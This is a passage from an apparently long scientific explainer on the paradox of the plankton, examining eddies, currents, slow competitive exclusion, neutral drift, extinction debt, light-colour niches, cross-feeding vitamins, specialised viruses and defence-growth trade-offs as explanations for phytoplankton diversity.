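A species that loses wherever it meets its competitor can still persist by reaching empty places first. Suppose that disturbance empties a tenth of all patches each month, and that the stronger competitor, A, colonises patches at a rate of 0.2 per month and displaces the weaker one, B, wherever it arrives. At equilibrium, A occupies half the patches. B loses patches at a rate of 0.1 per month to disturbance and another 0.1 to A, and only half of the patches are open to it. B can therefore increase from rarity only if it colonises at more than 0.4 per month, over twice A's rate. This form of coexistence requires patches that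 contain no A at all. In open water, a few surviving cells per litre would be enough for A to recover without recolonising.

### Eddies as shelters

Ocean eddies are rotating bodies of water, often 50 to 100 km across, that hold together for a long time. Little water crosses their edges, so each eddy could act as a separate patch. Currents between the eddies stretch the water into long, thin filaments.

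In 2000, Bracco and colleagues simulated two competing phytoplankton species in a turbulent ocean full of eddies. Later papers disagree about the result. Clayton, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2013), in *Dispersal, eddies, and the diversity of marine phytoplankton*, write that the species could coexist because eddies sheltered the weaker one. Bastine and Feudel (2010), in *Inhomogeneous dominance patterns of competing phytoplankton groups*, cite the work as showing that incomplete mixing can enhance coexistence. But Perruche, Rivière and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of surface quasi-geostrophic turbulence on phytoplankton competition and coexistence*, report that eddies only delayed the loss of the weaker species, which eventually disappeared both in this simulation and in a 2004 one that added upwelling nutrients.

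One would expect eddies to delay competitive exclusion, because one species in these simulations was the better competitor at every nutrient concentration. An eddy can protect the weaker species only while it keeps the stronger one out.

Perruche and colleagues changed this assumption. Their model has a small species that grows faster when nitrogen is scarce and a large one that grows faster when it is plentiful. With the light level and growth parameters they chose, the two species grow equally fast at about 0.17 millimoles of nitrogen per cubic metre. Grazers eat both species, and upward currents in the simulation bring nutrients from deep water. In still water, one species always excludes the other.

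When the water moved, both species persisted throughout a three-year simulation, and their average concentrations were roughly steady after the first 200 days. Upwelling was weak in the cores of eddies, where the small species excluded the large one. Upwelling was strongest in the filaments, where the large species was more common but the small one also survived. Eddies covered only 10% of the area, and filaments contained 90% of the phytoplankton.

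To test the importance of eddies, the researchers restarted the simulation from day 600 with the nutrient supply to eddy cores cut off. The small species no longer grew in the cores, but both species persisted across the whole area. When the researchers supplied nutrients only inside the cores, the large species almost died out. The small species therefore did not strictly need the refuge that the cores provided, while the large species depended on nutrients rising outside them.

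This is a better case for lasting coexistence than the earlier simulations, because the currents keep producing some conditions that favor one species and others that favor the other. But the researchers started both species at equal concentrations and did not test whether either could recover from rarity. Over the 600 days covered by the statistics, a steady decline of 0.01 per day would be obvious because it would shrink a species about 400-fold, but a decline of 0.0001 per day would shrink it by only 6% and could easily go unnoticed.

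### Species that currents carry in

Fronts, the narrow boundaries between water masses, also separate communities. For *Latitudinal gradients and ocean fronts strongly influence protist communities*, Sturm, Morton and colleagues (2024) sampled along more than 3,000 km of the South Pacific. Protists, mostly single-celled organisms whose cells have nuclei, include much of the phytoplankton. Differences across fronts are consistent with different species doing best in different water, but they could also reflect limited movement across the boundary.

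Where water masses meet, currents can bring together species that grew in different places. To measure this effect, Clayton and colleagues ran eight-year simulations of 78 types of phytoplankton in the global ocean. They ran the model once on a coarse grid with cells about one degree wide and once on a grid of about 18 km, fine enough to represent many eddies. They counted a type as present in a grid cell if it made up more than 0.001% of the phytoplankton biomass there.

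The finer grid raised the average number of types per cell from 5.3 to 6.9. Worldwide, however, the same 32 types survived above the threshold in both simulations. Faster currents and eddies spread these types more widely but did not help any others survive.

The model also showed two kinds of residents. Locally adapted types grew faster than they died and exported cells to other places. Immigrants died faster than they grew and would have disappeared without currents bringing more. Most types in the tropics and subtropics were immigrants. The subtropical types had similar R* values, so exclusion was slow compared with transport. In the Gulf Stream and other currents along the western edges of oceans, most types were locally adapted, because rising nutrients let species from different regions grow together.

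A smaller model in the same paper shows the effect of immigration. Two regions, each with a single species, feed water into a third. The species with the higher R* would lose there if the third region were isolated, but it persists as long as its home region supplies new cells. With enough additional nutrients, both species can grow in the third region.

Immigration explains why a sample can contain more species than local conditions could support. But in the model the weaker competitor has a home region to itself, so the model does not explain how that species survives there. The global simulation addresses this better, since different types do best in different climates. Even so, 46 of its 78 types fell below the threshold everywhere.

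Currents may also affect how many species are rare. *Coalescent dynamics of planktonic communities* (2022) uses a model to trace the ancestry of sampled organisms backward in time while currents move them. The model predicts that currents make the number of species fall more steeply with abundance, so a larger share of species are rare. The paper compares these predictions with DNA surveys of the ocean and lakes, and reports that ocean currents increase the abundance of rare species. The steepness depends on details of the model and on how similar two DNA sequences must be to count as one species. Because the model gives no species a competitive advantage, it cannot test whether currents would let a weaker competitor survive.

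### Can stirring or clumping rescue a weaker competitor?

Some models suggest that patchiness can help species coexist even when the habitat favours none of them. *Competing Populations in Flows with Chaotic Mixing* simulates water flowing past an obstacle, such as a current passing an island. The flow stretches and folds the populations into fractal threads, with fine structure at every scale. In the simulations, two species competing for the same resource approach a steady state in which both persist.

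This result challenges the objection more directly than a model with two habitats does, because the species share one resource and drift passively with the water. The proposed cause is the structure of the flow, so the result applies to open water that stirring never fully mixes. It does not imply that unequal competitors would coexist in a closed lake, where the same water keeps recirculating.

Falgueras-Cano, Falgueras-Cano and Moya (2022), in *Aggregated Distribution as an Explanation for the Paradox of Plankton*, simulated clumping without currents. Organisms in their model compete for limited resources within the cells of a grid, and their offspring spread across the grid either evenly or in clumps. Clumping overcrowds some cells and leaves others nearly empty, so the strongest species loses many of its offspring, and weaker species find places with little competition.

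In one simulation, species averaging between three and six offspring were all still present after 400 generations when clumping was strongest. In a larger one, 50 species with between 10 and 59 offspring each competed in a habitat with room for more than 800 million organisms. The more uneven the distribution, the more species persisted and the longer they lasted. But Falgueras-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not allow limitless coexistence. Longer persistence may only mean that exclusion was delayed, and they did not report starting each species at low numbers to see whether it would increase. The comparison with plankton also depends on species clumping separately. If currents gathered all of them into the same places, the weaker species would face just as much competition.

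### A 2026 study of fluctuating growth and diffusion

In September 2026, Visco and colleagues published a model of plankton patchiness that combines random changes in growth with movement through the water. It follows one species, chosen to represent a typical member of the community, along a line:

∂n/∂t = β + gn − n²/c + σnξ + D ∂²n/∂x²

Here n is the species' density at position x and time t. The term β represents arrivals from elsewhere or rare blooms, g is growth per head, and c determines how strongly crowding reduces growth. Random noise, ξ, makes the growth rate fluctuate with strength σ, and D measures how fast currents and mixing spread the cells. The fluctuations create differences in density between neighbouring places, which spreading then evens out. The distance over which densities remain similar, called the correlation length, is roughly 4D/σ².

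The researchers tested the model on roughly weekly counts from a station in the Gulf of Naples, a global DNA survey, and chlorophyll measurements along ship routes. In the Naples counts, the average squared change in abundance rose with the square of abundance, both for individual species and for whole groups. This would be expected if changing conditions affect all of a species' cells together. If cells divided and died independently, the average squared change would rise only in proportion to abundance.

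Correlations also faded with distance roughly as the model predicts. For bacteria and other cells without nuclei, the correlation length was between 100 and 10,000 km on most routes. For chlorophyll on one Pacific route, it was only about 7 km. Correlation length accounted for about half of the variation between routes in how quickly the variance of abundance grew with distance. The model overestimated the exponent that describes patchiness in chlorophyll. The paper links this error to nutrient-poor water, where local upwelling may matter. The evidence on fluctuations over time comes from a single coastal site.

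The study shows that fluctuating growth and mixing can explain many patterns in where plankton live. It does not test whether they prevent competitive exclusion, because the model treats species as statistically alike and its arrival term keeps any population from dying out.

The fitted values suggest that arrivals matter a great deal. In the model without movement along the line, a population can last without arrivals only if g is greater than σ²/2, since fluctuations otherwise drive it towards zero. Visco and colleagues account for moderate movement by using a smaller value of σ in the same equation. They estimate an exponent, 2(1 − g/σ²), from how the number of species falls with abundance. A population can last without arrivals only if this exponent is below 1, but in a representative sample of organisms whose cells have nuclei, it was 1.9. Taken at face value, this means that a typical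 species in the sample would disappear locally if no cells came in from elsewhere.

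## When exclusion is too slow to finish

A slightly weaker competitor can persist for a long time even without a refuge or a change of season. Some of the diversity in a lake may therefore consist of species that are slowly being excluded.

### How long exclusion takes

Suppose A's growth rate per head exceeds B's by a constant amount, s. The ratio of B to A then shrinks by a factor of e^(−st) in time t. The exclusion time, meaning the time the losing competitor takes to fall to a stated low level, is

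T = ln(F) / s

where F is the factor by which the ratio has to fall. If growth rates vary, s is the difference between their long-run averages. For a fall from equal numbers to one in a million, ln(F) is about 13.8. The last column of the table uses a fall to one in 10¹⁵, roughly the point at which a single cell of B would remain in the lake of 10¹⁵ cells described earlier.

| Difference in growth rates | Time to one in a million | Time to one in 10¹⁵ |
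|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per day (10%) | 138 days | 345 days |
| 0.01 per day (1%) | 3.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 0.001 per day (0.1%) | 38 years | 95 years |
| 0.0001 per day (0.01%) | 378 years | 946 years |

The time exclusion takes depends much more on the difference in growth rates than on how exclusion is defined. Making the definition a billion times stricter makes exclusion take only 2.5 times as long, while making the difference in growth rates one-tenth as large makes it take ten times as long.

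The formula also describes how a larger community loses species. Suppose 30 species start out equally common, with growth rates spaced evenly over a range of 0.1 per day. After one year, 11 of them are still above a millionth of the best competitor's abundance, and after ten years only two are. The poorest competitors disappear within months, and then the losses slow down because the remaining species have nearly equal growth rates.

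### Drift among equal species

If s is zero, the formula gives an infinite exclusion time. Neutral theory, developed by the ecologist Stephen Hubbell, starts from this case. It assumes that species are equivalent "in all important ecological respects" (Leibold and McPeek 2006, *Coexistence of the Niche and Neutral Perspectives in Community Ecology*), so every individual has the same chance of dying and of reproducing, whatever its species. Population sizes still change at random, a process called ecological drift, and a species is lost when its population falls to zero. Without newcomers, drift eventually leaves a single species.

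Drift is extremely slow in large populations. The earlier estimate for a billion cells comes from a formula that Hutchinson used for the probability p that a species has died out after t generations:

p = [t / (1 + t)]^N₀, or approximately t = −N₀ / ln(p)

N₀ is the starting number of cells. With N₀ at a billion and p at 1%, this gives the earlier figure of 220 million generations, or over a million years. Hutchinson noted that fewer than half a dozen lakes are that old.

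The time drift takes to eliminate a species is proportional to the number of cells, so a species with a million cells reaches the same 1% risk after about 220,000 generations, or 600 years at one division a day. The time a better competitor takes to exclude a species grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. In a large population, even a minute disadvantage therefore matters more than chance. Losing one ten-millionth of its cells per generation would reduce a species' expected number of cells from a billion to one in about 207 million generations. Over the same period, drift alone would have only about a 1% chance of eliminating it.

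Immigration and the evolution of new species can balance the loss of species. Hubbell summarised this balance as θ = 2Jυ, where J is the number of individuals and υ is the rate at which species are added, by immigration in a local community or by speciation in a whole region. A higher θ means more species. Behrenfeld and colleagues simulated communities of 10,000, 100,000 and a million individuals, each starting with 10,000 species. In each generation, every individual divided once, and then half of the resulting individuals died at random. The smallest community lost more than 5% of its species in the first generation, while the largest took about 100 generations to lose that share. When a few immigrants arrived in each generation, the number of species settled at a level proportional to both community size and immigration rate.

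Lakes do not fit this prediction well. Hutchinson cited surveys of Finnish lakes and of 15 Indonesian lakes in which the number of phytoplankton species did not correlate with lake area. He thought species from the shore might explain this, because they have more influence on the plankton of small lakes but are more varied around large ones.

### The inverted paradox

Behrenfeld and colleagues argued in 2021 that drift is so slow in plankton that the paradox should be reversed. They start from the wide spacing between cells, which they take as a sign that cells rarely compete directly. In *Phytoplankton community structuring in the absence of resource-based competitive exclusion*, Behrenfeld, Bisson and colleagues (2022) recall that Edward Hulburt had already used field measurements to argue that this spacing resolves the paradox. They estimate that neighbouring cells are on average 380 body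 lengths apart in the poorest waters and still 130 apart in the richest.

If cells do not compete for nutrients, random drift in their numbers might be all that removes species. Behrenfeld and colleagues considered a body of ocean water one metre deep and a kilometre wide, about the distance over which currents mix the surface in a day. It holds between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ cells. If it started with 10,000 species, drift would take at least 100 million generations to remove 5% of them, which is hundreds of thousands of years at one division a day, and it would take longer in larger bodies of water. Neutral theory therefore allows for an enormous number of species. The inverted paradox is why there are so few, since surveys suggest only tens of thousands of kinds of plankton, compared with hundreds of thousands of land plants.

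The paper's answer is a process it calls trophic exclusion. Grazers eat phytoplankton about as fast as the cells divide. If they eat cells of a certain size regardless of species, the species that divide faster make up a larger share of those cells with each generation. In one simulation, 200 species had division rates between 0.6 and 1 per day. The slower ones disappeared until the rest were so similar that their survival depended largely on chance.

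Trophic exclusion follows the same arithmetic as competition for a nutrient, except that grazing, not a nutrient shortage, limits the total population. In the simulation, the slowest-growing species would decline a millionfold relative to the fastest in about 50 days. Because grazers tend to choose prey by size, exclusion happens separately within each size class, so small, fast-growing species do not necessarily exclude large, slow-growing ones.

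DNA from the Tara Oceans expedition, which sampled plankton around the world, gives some support to this account. Cells one micrometre wide are about 100,000 times as numerous as cells 20 micrometres wide, so neutral theory predicts a similar difference in the number of species. In the samples, the number of species per micrometre of cell width differed only a little more than 20-fold over that range. Behrenfeld and colleagues explain the remaining difference by how genome size, and cell size with it, changes during evolution. The comparison is good evidence against drift alone, but it does not show that grazing is the reason. Using the same Tara data, Pigani, Hay Mele and colleagues (2024) found in *Deviation from neutral species abundance distributions unveils geographical differences* that the abundances of diatom species also depart from neutral patterns.

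The argument from spacing is weaker than the argument from numbers. Ward (2024), in *How phytoplankton compete for nutrients despite vast intercellular separation*, calculated how fast widely spaced cells could deplete the water around them. The time to halve a nutrient's concentration is

t = ln(2) / (4πRκP)

where R is the radius of a cell, κ (kappa) is how fast the nutrient diffuses, and P is the number of cells per cubic metre. *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny cyanobacterium, can reach 100 billion cells per cubic metre with some 400 cell widths between neighbours. At that density it could halve the concentration in 22 minutes. This is an upper limit on speed, since it assumes that nothing replenishes the nutrient and that cells absorb all that reaches them. But even a rate hundreds of times slower would deplete the water within days.

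Cells that never meet can still exploit the same nutrient supply, even though they can't obstruct one another. Ward compares a cell to the 22-metre-wide spillway of a California reservoir, which could lower the 80-square-kilometre lake by a metre in 16 hours. Behrenfeld, Bisson and colleagues themselves accept that abundant groups change the nutrient concentration that all cells experience, and the standard model of competition requires nothing more. Ward adds that plankton can compete for nutrients and still coexist neutrally, because they may be equally good competitors.

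### Equal species in a fluctuating environment

Large numbers protect a species from drift but not, as the earlier example of random warm and cool spells showed, from weather that affects all its cells at once. Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2025), in *Fluctuating growth rates link turnover and unevenness in species-rich communities*, extended the analysis from two species to hundreds or thousands. In their model, the density nᵢ of species i changes as

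dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ [rᵢ(t) − μN − εnᵢ] + λ

Here rᵢ(t) is the growth rate of species i without competition. It fluctuates randomly around an average that all species share. N is the total density of all species, μ is the strength of competition between any two individuals, ε is any extra competition within a species, and λ is immigration.

With ε and λ set to zero, a few species take over, although none is better than the others on average. The time this takes is roughly proportional to

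ln(S) / γ, where γ = 2σ²τ

S is the number of species at the start, σ is the typical size of the fluctuations in growth, and τ is roughly how long a good or bad spell lasts. Because the time depends on S only through its logarithm, a community of 10,000 species takes only twice as long as one of 100. In a simulation of 100 species, growth rates typically differed from the average by 5%, and good or bad spells lasted about ten generations. A handful of species dominated within a few hundred generations, and a single species within a few thousand.

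The total number of individuals does not appear in the formula. Mallmin and colleagues also varied the density at which a species counts as extinct, from a thousandth of the community's capacity to a trillionth, and the time until one species remained changed less than tenfold.

This result undermines the premise of the inverted paradox that only drift threatens species of equal fitness. Behrenfeld and colleagues reason that species with similar average growth rates can all coexist in a variable environment. As in the example of warm and cool spells, this can be true when the variation is perfectly regular, but not when it is random.

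Increasing competition within each species lengthened the time before substantial losses by many orders of magnitude. But a species that limits itself more than it limits others has an advantage when rare, so its persistence is no longer a case of slow exclusion. Linking separate patches that fluctuated independently also lengthened the time by many orders of magnitude, with each doubling of the number of patches multiplying it by about ten.

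### Extinction debt

An extinction debt is a loss of species that is already determined but not yet complete. The term comes from *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), which modelled species in a patchy habitat. In the model, even moderate habitat destruction eliminated the best competitor from the remaining patches, generations after the damage. As destruction increased, more species died out, in order from the best competitor to the poorest.

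The earlier example of competitors that colonise empty patches shows how this can happen. Species A colonises at a rate of 0.2 per month, and disturbance empties a tenth of all patches each month, so A can persist only if at least half of the habitat is usable. If destruction leaves 45%, A's growth rate when rare is 0.2 × 0.45 − 0.1, or −0.01 per month. A may still occupy many patches at first, but it declines towards zero. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes more than 57 years. The best competitor is the most vulnerable to habitat destruction if it is also the slowest coloniser.

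Competition from new arrivals can also create an extinction debt. Introduced plants have so far driven few native plants extinct. *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013) examined a Californian landscape where European grasses have pushed native plants into patches of habitat that the grasses cannot use. These refuges are now smaller and produce fewer seeds, and the land between them is harder for seeds to cross. Where the paper's model predicted that a native species would die out, the process could take hundreds of years, so the species' presence today is poor evidence that it can live alongside the grasses.

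Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, estimated the pace of such losses from 385 observations in 43 studies. For birds in an isolated remnant of 10 square kilometres, half of the eventual extinctions occur within 351 years, but the first occurs in less than ten. Losses are rapid at first and then much slower, as in the example of 30 species with evenly spaced growth rates. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* found a similar pattern in a model where species have different niches, so extinction debt does not depend on assuming that species are equal.

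Extinction debts last longest in species with long generations. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* reports that, in 147 remnants of European grassland, the number of long-lived specialist plant species matched the past landscape better than the present one. Short-lived specialist butterflies showed no sign of a debt after about 40 years. A phytoplankton species that divides once a day goes through more than 14,000 generations in that time. A debt could last for decades in plankton only if the losing species were very slightly worse competitors, or if new cells of those species kept arriving.

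### Two objections and the replies to them

Chesson and Huntly objected to slow exclusion as an explanation of diversity, first because it depends on species being almost equal, which is a fragile condition. For a species to take about 1,000 years to dwindle from half of a lake's cells to a single one, its growth rate can be no more than about 0.0001 per day below its competitors'. If it grows at 0.5 per day, that is a difference of one part in 5,000. A slight change in temperature or grazing, or a useful mutation in one of the competitors, could easily open a wider gap.

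Exclusion could itself produce near-equality, because it removes the species that differ most, so those left after a long time should be similar. This would explain why the survivors are alike, but not why there are so many. In the earlier example, 30 species fell to two in ten years. For 30 to remain after ten years, the starting pool would need about 800 species with growth rates in the same range. For 30 to remain after a century, it would need about 8,000.

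Lake, Hubbell and Borda de Agua (2008) cite work by Hubbell showing that functionally equivalent species can evolve in some circumstances and then coexist. They also cite a finding that exclusion can take much longer when offspring fail to reach every suitable site, which is easier to imagine in a forest than in well-stirred water. But evolution can also produce unequal competitors. When Behrenfeld and colleagues let new species arise that divided slightly faster than any existing one, the newcomers eliminated species that had previously done well.

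Chesson and Huntly's other objection is that slow loss does not explain how the diversity arose. A small difference in growth rates slows a newcomer's rise as well as a resident's exclusion. If a newcomer's growth rate is 0.001 per day higher than a resident's, it takes 38 years to rise from one in a million to equal numbers, and only then does it start to replace the resident. If it has no advantage, only luck can make it common. In a neutral community of a billion cells, the descendants of one new cell have a one-in-a-billion chance of eventually taking over.

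Immigration is the most convincing explanation for coexistence in a single lake, and it works best when exclusion is slow. A losing species' population levels off when daily arrivals equal daily losses. Its size is then the number of cells arriving each day divided by the species' disadvantage, s. A hundred arrivals a day maintain 1,000 cells if s is 0.1 per day, but 100,000 cells if it is 0.001. The species must still be able to persist wherever the immigrants come from.

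For the ocean as a whole, new species have to evolve. In a neutral community of 10¹⁷ cells, one new species for every ten trillion births would give a θ of 20,000, so speciation could sustain great diversity if species were equal. If they are not, speciation has much less time to replace those being excluded. A species with a disadvantage of 0.001 per day falls a millionfold in 38 years. For the same decline to take a million years, the disadvantage would have to be below 0.00000004 per day.

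### Telling slow exclusion from stable coexistence

The most direct test for telling slow exclusion from stable coexistence is to start the same two species, A and B, in different proportions and see whose share grows. If A is slowly excluding B, B's share shrinks whether B is common or rare, whereas under stable coexistence the rarer species' share grows.

| | B starts at 1% | A starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
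| Stable coexistence | B gains | A gains |
| Slow exclusion of B | A gains | A gains |
| Neutral drift | No consistent trend | No consistent trend |
| The common species wins | A gains | B gains |

*Competitive Lotka-Volterra systems with random catastrophes* (2026) applies the same test to a model with random catastrophes. In an experiment, the test can easily detect strong stabilisation. If a rare species grows faster than its competitor by 0.02 per day, the ratio between them more than triples in 60 days. Very slow exclusion is harder to detect, because a disadvantage of 0.001 per day changes the ratio by only 6% in that time, about as much as the random error from counting 1,000 cells of each species at the start and again at the end. If the ratio hardly changes, as in the first ten days of Siegel and colleagues' diatom experiment, the species may be nearly equal or only weakly stabilised.

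Long records can extend the test. Under slow exclusion, the logarithm of the ratio of two species' abundances drifts steadily in one direction. If the species are equal on average but fluctuate at random, the ratio wanders further from its starting point over time. If they coexist stably, it keeps returning to the same range. Mallmin and colleagues found a related difference in the composition of whole communities when they compared samples taken far apart in time. The similarity index they used, which is 1 for identical communities and 0 for those with nothing in common, fell below 0.15 where random exclusion dominated but stayed above 0.5 where self-limitation and immigration were strong.

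Immigration complicates this evidence because it can also keep a species within a steady range, as it may have done for the diatoms of Linsley Pond. Laboratory cultures without immigration avoid this problem, but few experiments run long enough to reveal a difference of 0.001 per day.

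## Explanations that do not need a departure from equilibrium

The limit of k species on k resources is a problem for plankton only if k is small. Most of the explanations so far are ways around the limit that assume a small k, but ecologists may have counted too few limiting factors. If there were thirty, thirty species could coexist at equilibrium without any paradox.

Overlooked nutrients probably can't explain how so many phytoplankton species coexist. Borics, Abonyi and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Freshwater phytoplankton diversity* that limitation by different nutrients, including trace nutrients, accounts for only a small part of phytoplankton diversity. Better candidates are the separate colours of light, compounds that one species releases and another needs, and enemies that attack particular species.

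### Dividing the colours of light

Competition for a single colour of light works much like competition for a single nutrient. Luimstra, Verspagen and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in water color shift competition between phytoplankton species*, define a species' critical light intensity, the average intensity in the water at which its growth just balances its losses:

I* = m / (φk)

Here m is the loss rate, k is how strongly the species absorbs that colour, and φ is how efficiently it turns the absorbed light into growth. The species with the lowest I* wins, just as the species with the lowest R* wins when species compete for one nutrient.

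Sunlight contains many colours, and species absorb them with different pigments. Among the smallest cyanobacteria, red cells have a pigment that absorbs green light, and green cells have one that absorbs red light. Stomp and Huisman (2007) describe laboratory experiments in which the red cells won in green light, the green cells won in red light, and the two coexisted in white light.

Two species can share two colours stably only if each is the better competitor for one colour and absorbs relatively more of that colour than its rival. Luimstra and colleagues tested a pair that barely meets the second condition. In blue light, the green alga *Chlorella* had a critical intensity of 7.0 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, against 28.8 for the cyanobacterium *Synechocystis*. In red light, *Synechocystis* was slightly better, at 9.5 against 10.4. The researchers grew the two together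 in four mixtures of blue and red light, starting one culture in each mixture with 90% *Chlorella* and another with 90% *Synechocystis*.

*Chlorella* won whenever at least a third of the light was blue, and *Synechocystis* won in pure red light. The starting proportions never changed the winner, and the two never coexisted. They absorb red and blue light in almost the same ratio (0.51 for *Chlorella* and 0.55 for *Synechocystis*), so the model allows coexistence only in a very narrow range of red and blue mixtures. Two abundant marine cyanobacteria, *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus*, differ much more in their ratios of green to blue absorption (0.20 and 0.96), and the model predicts that they coexist over a broad range.

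Species that compete equally well for nutrients can also differ in how they use light. Burson, Stomp and colleagues (2019), in *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation*, attribute the coexistence of such species to their use of different parts of the light spectrum. According to a 2020 summary of the work, the researchers brought phytoplankton from the North Sea into the laboratory, where two species coexisted. When grown separately, the two competed equally well for phosphorus, so an ecologist who measured only phosphorus might have thought they were a neutral pair.

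### Light in a column of water

Heggerud, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Niche differentiation in the light spectrum promotes coexistence of phytoplankton species*, added depth to this theory. In their model, cells sink or float while turbulence mixes them, and light of wavelength λ fades with depth x according to

I(λ, x) = I_in(λ) exp[−K(λ)x − k₁(λ)U₁(x) − k₂(λ)U₂(x)]

I_in is the light at the surface, K is absorption by the water and whatever is dissolved or suspended in it, and kᵢ is absorption by species i. Uᵢ(x) is the number of cells of species i above depth x. A species therefore shades its competitors only at the wavelengths it absorbs.

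Heggerud and colleagues measured the difference between two species' absorption spectra on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At 0, with growth and death rates also equal, the species that stays closer to the surface excludes the other. At 1, the species don't compete, so both persist if each could survive alone. In simulations with intermediate values, a large enough difference in spectra often allowed coexistence even when one species floated better.

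Heggerud and colleagues also proved that any number of species can coexist if each absorbs its own part of the spectrum and has a low enough death rate. As a solution to the paradox, this depends on pigments that absorb implausibly narrow bands of light. In their simulation of 100 species, each absorption peak had a standard deviation of one nanometre, while visible light spans about 300. Real phytoplankton all contain chlorophyll *a*, which absorbs both blue and red light. In competition with a species that absorbed all colours, a specialist died out if its band was too narrow. They acknowledge that real spectra are probably not so specialised, and that coexistence among very many species may not survive small changes in the model's parameters.

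Dufour, Garczarek and colleagues (2025), in *Competition for light color between marine Synechococcus strains*, cite earlier work that identified five colour niches in natural waters: violet, blue, green, orange and red. The orange and red niches occur only in fresh water, estuaries and near coasts. Dufour and colleagues grew together three strains from the same site in the Red Sea. In dim light, the blue specialist won in blue light and the green specialist won in green. The third strain, which adjusts its pigments to the available colour, lost in both but outcompeted the specialists in bright blue light.

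Field distributions fit this pattern. According to *The “Dark Side” of Picocyanobacteria*, cells rich in the green-absorbing pigment are common in clear water, and those rich in the red-absorbing pigment in murkier water, where red light dominates. In simulations by Heggerud and colleagues, red and green cyanobacteria coexisted over a range of turbidity, with red cells dominant in clear water and green cells in turbid water. At still higher turbidity, only one type survived. So colour probably adds a few limiting factors to a lake, but far fewer than thirty.

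### A vitamin from a weaker competitor

Hutchinson suggested that a stronger competitor might need a vitamin that a weaker one releases. This is a form of commensalism, in which one species benefits from another without directly helping or harming it, although here the two also compete for a nutrient.

In the earlier example of two species sharing one nutrient, A had an R* of 0.1 and B had an R* of 0.2, so A excluded B. Suppose A also needs a vitamin that only B supplies. As A spreads, it lowers the nutrient concentration and B declines. With fewer B cells, less vitamin enters the water, A's growth slows, and the nutrient recovers enough for B to stop declining.

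At equilibrium the nutrient concentration is 0.2, where B's growth matches its losses. A could grow at 0.4 per day on that much nutrient, but the vitamin shortage limits it to 0.25, which matches its losses. If an average B cell releases enough vitamin over its lifetime to make four A cells, and none is wasted, there will be four A cells for every B cell. A is the stronger competitor and is more common, but it cannot eliminate B without losing its vitamin supply.

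This doesn't break the equilibrium limit, because the vitamin is a second limiting factor. It also works only while the vitamin is scarce. If bacteria or an inflowing stream supplied enough of the vitamin, A would no longer depend on B and would exclude B. For thirty species to coexist this way, there would have to be many such compounds, each scarce and with the right producer. The cross-feeding communities described earlier exchange dozens of chemicals, but the communities that greatly exceeded the limit were chaotic.

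### Enemies that follow their prey

Predators and viruses can add limiting factors too, but only some kinds of killing do this. Without enemies, A and B coexist at equilibrium only if

μ_A(R) = m and μ_B(R) = m

where μ is growth per head. As before, these two equations have one unknown, the nutrient concentration R, and no value of R satisfies both.

Suppose something now kills an extra fraction h of each species each day. Both loss rates become m + h, but h is fixed, so R is still the only unknown. If h is 0.1, A's R* rises from 0.1 to about 0.16 and B's from 0.2 to about 0.32, so A still wins. Killing the two species at different fixed rates could change the winner, but they would coexist only by coincidence.

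A virus that infects only A is different, because its numbers depend on A's. Let V be the density of the virus, a its rate of attack, e the number of new viruses from each killed cell, and d the rate at which viruses decay. At equilibrium,

μ_A(R) = m + aV

μ_B(R) = m

e a N_A = d

The second equation sets the nutrient at 0.2, the break-even level for B. At that level, A would gain 0.15 per day after its ordinary losses, so the first equation requires the virus to kill A at that rate. The third equation sets A's density, N_A, at the level where the virus just replaces itself. V is now a second unknown, and the virus is a second limiting factor.

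Suppose the virus's numbers hold steady when A's density is 100, and the inflow carries enough nutrient for B to reach 490 on its own. If the nutrient in killed cells doesn't return to the water, A settles at 100 and B at 330. Either species can recover from rarity. When A is rare, its virus dwindles and A can grow at up to 0.15 per day. When B is rare, the virus still holds A to about 100, which leaves plenty of nutrient for B.

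An enemy such as a grazer helps the weaker competitor only if it takes a larger fraction of the species that would otherwise win. If it takes the same fraction of both species, A still excludes B, as in the trophic exclusion that Behrenfeld and colleagues proposed. A rise or fall in the enemy's numbers does not by itself help B.

In principle, one nutrient can support n species if every species except the poorest competitor has its own specialised enemy. This is the idea behind the "kill the winner" hypothesis, which the microbiologists T. Frede Thingstad and Risto Lignell introduced in 1997 using models of marine bacteria. Grazing limits the total number of bacteria in these models, while viruses keep the fastest-growing types from taking over. In laboratory cultures of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, viruses have allowed a fast-growing, susceptible strain to coexist with a slower, resistant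 one.

Unlike colours of light, specialised viruses could be numerous enough to account for dozens of species. But Tao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interspecific information use facilitates species coexistence in ecosystems*, note that kill the winner becomes less effective when chance events are included. A virus or its host can die out when its numbers are low, and a host that has lost its virus can take over. In a 2017 model with finite populations, one extinction followed another unless viruses and hosts kept evolving. Evolution maintained diversity, but the set of species changed over time.

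### Defence and growth in Lake Constance

A single grazer can help two species coexist if one grows faster and the other is harder to eat. Ehrlich, Kath and Gaedke (2020), in *The shape of a defense-growth trade-off governs seasonal trait dynamics*, looked for this trade-off in Lake Constance, using 853 measurements of phytoplankton taken between 1979 and 1999. They grouped the organisms into 36 types, each a single species or a set of similar species. They defined defence as 1 minus edibility, which they based mainly on how readily water fleas eat each type.

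Better-defended types tended to grow more slowly (rank correlation −0.61), and none combined the strongest defence with the fastest growth. The community shifted along this trade-off every year. From early spring to summer, as grazing increased, average defence rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the average maximum growth rate fell from 1.57 to 1.18 per day.

Ehrlich and colleagues then built a model with one nutrient and one population of grazers. The growth rate per head of species i is

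rᵢR/(K + R) − G(1 − δᵢ)Z/(H + P) − m

The first term is growth on the nutrient. In the second, Z is the density of grazers, δᵢ is the species' defence, P is the total density of phytoplankton, and G and H set how fast the grazers feed. The grazers multiply when they eat well, so Z is a limiting factor, unlike the remaining losses, m, which are fixed and the same for every species.

The simulations began with 199 species. With few grazers, two very similar species survived in the long term, and with many grazers only one did. No more than two survived under a hypothetical trade-off curve that bent the other way. The counting argument predicts this limit of two for one nutrient and one grazer, which is far below the 36 types in the lake.

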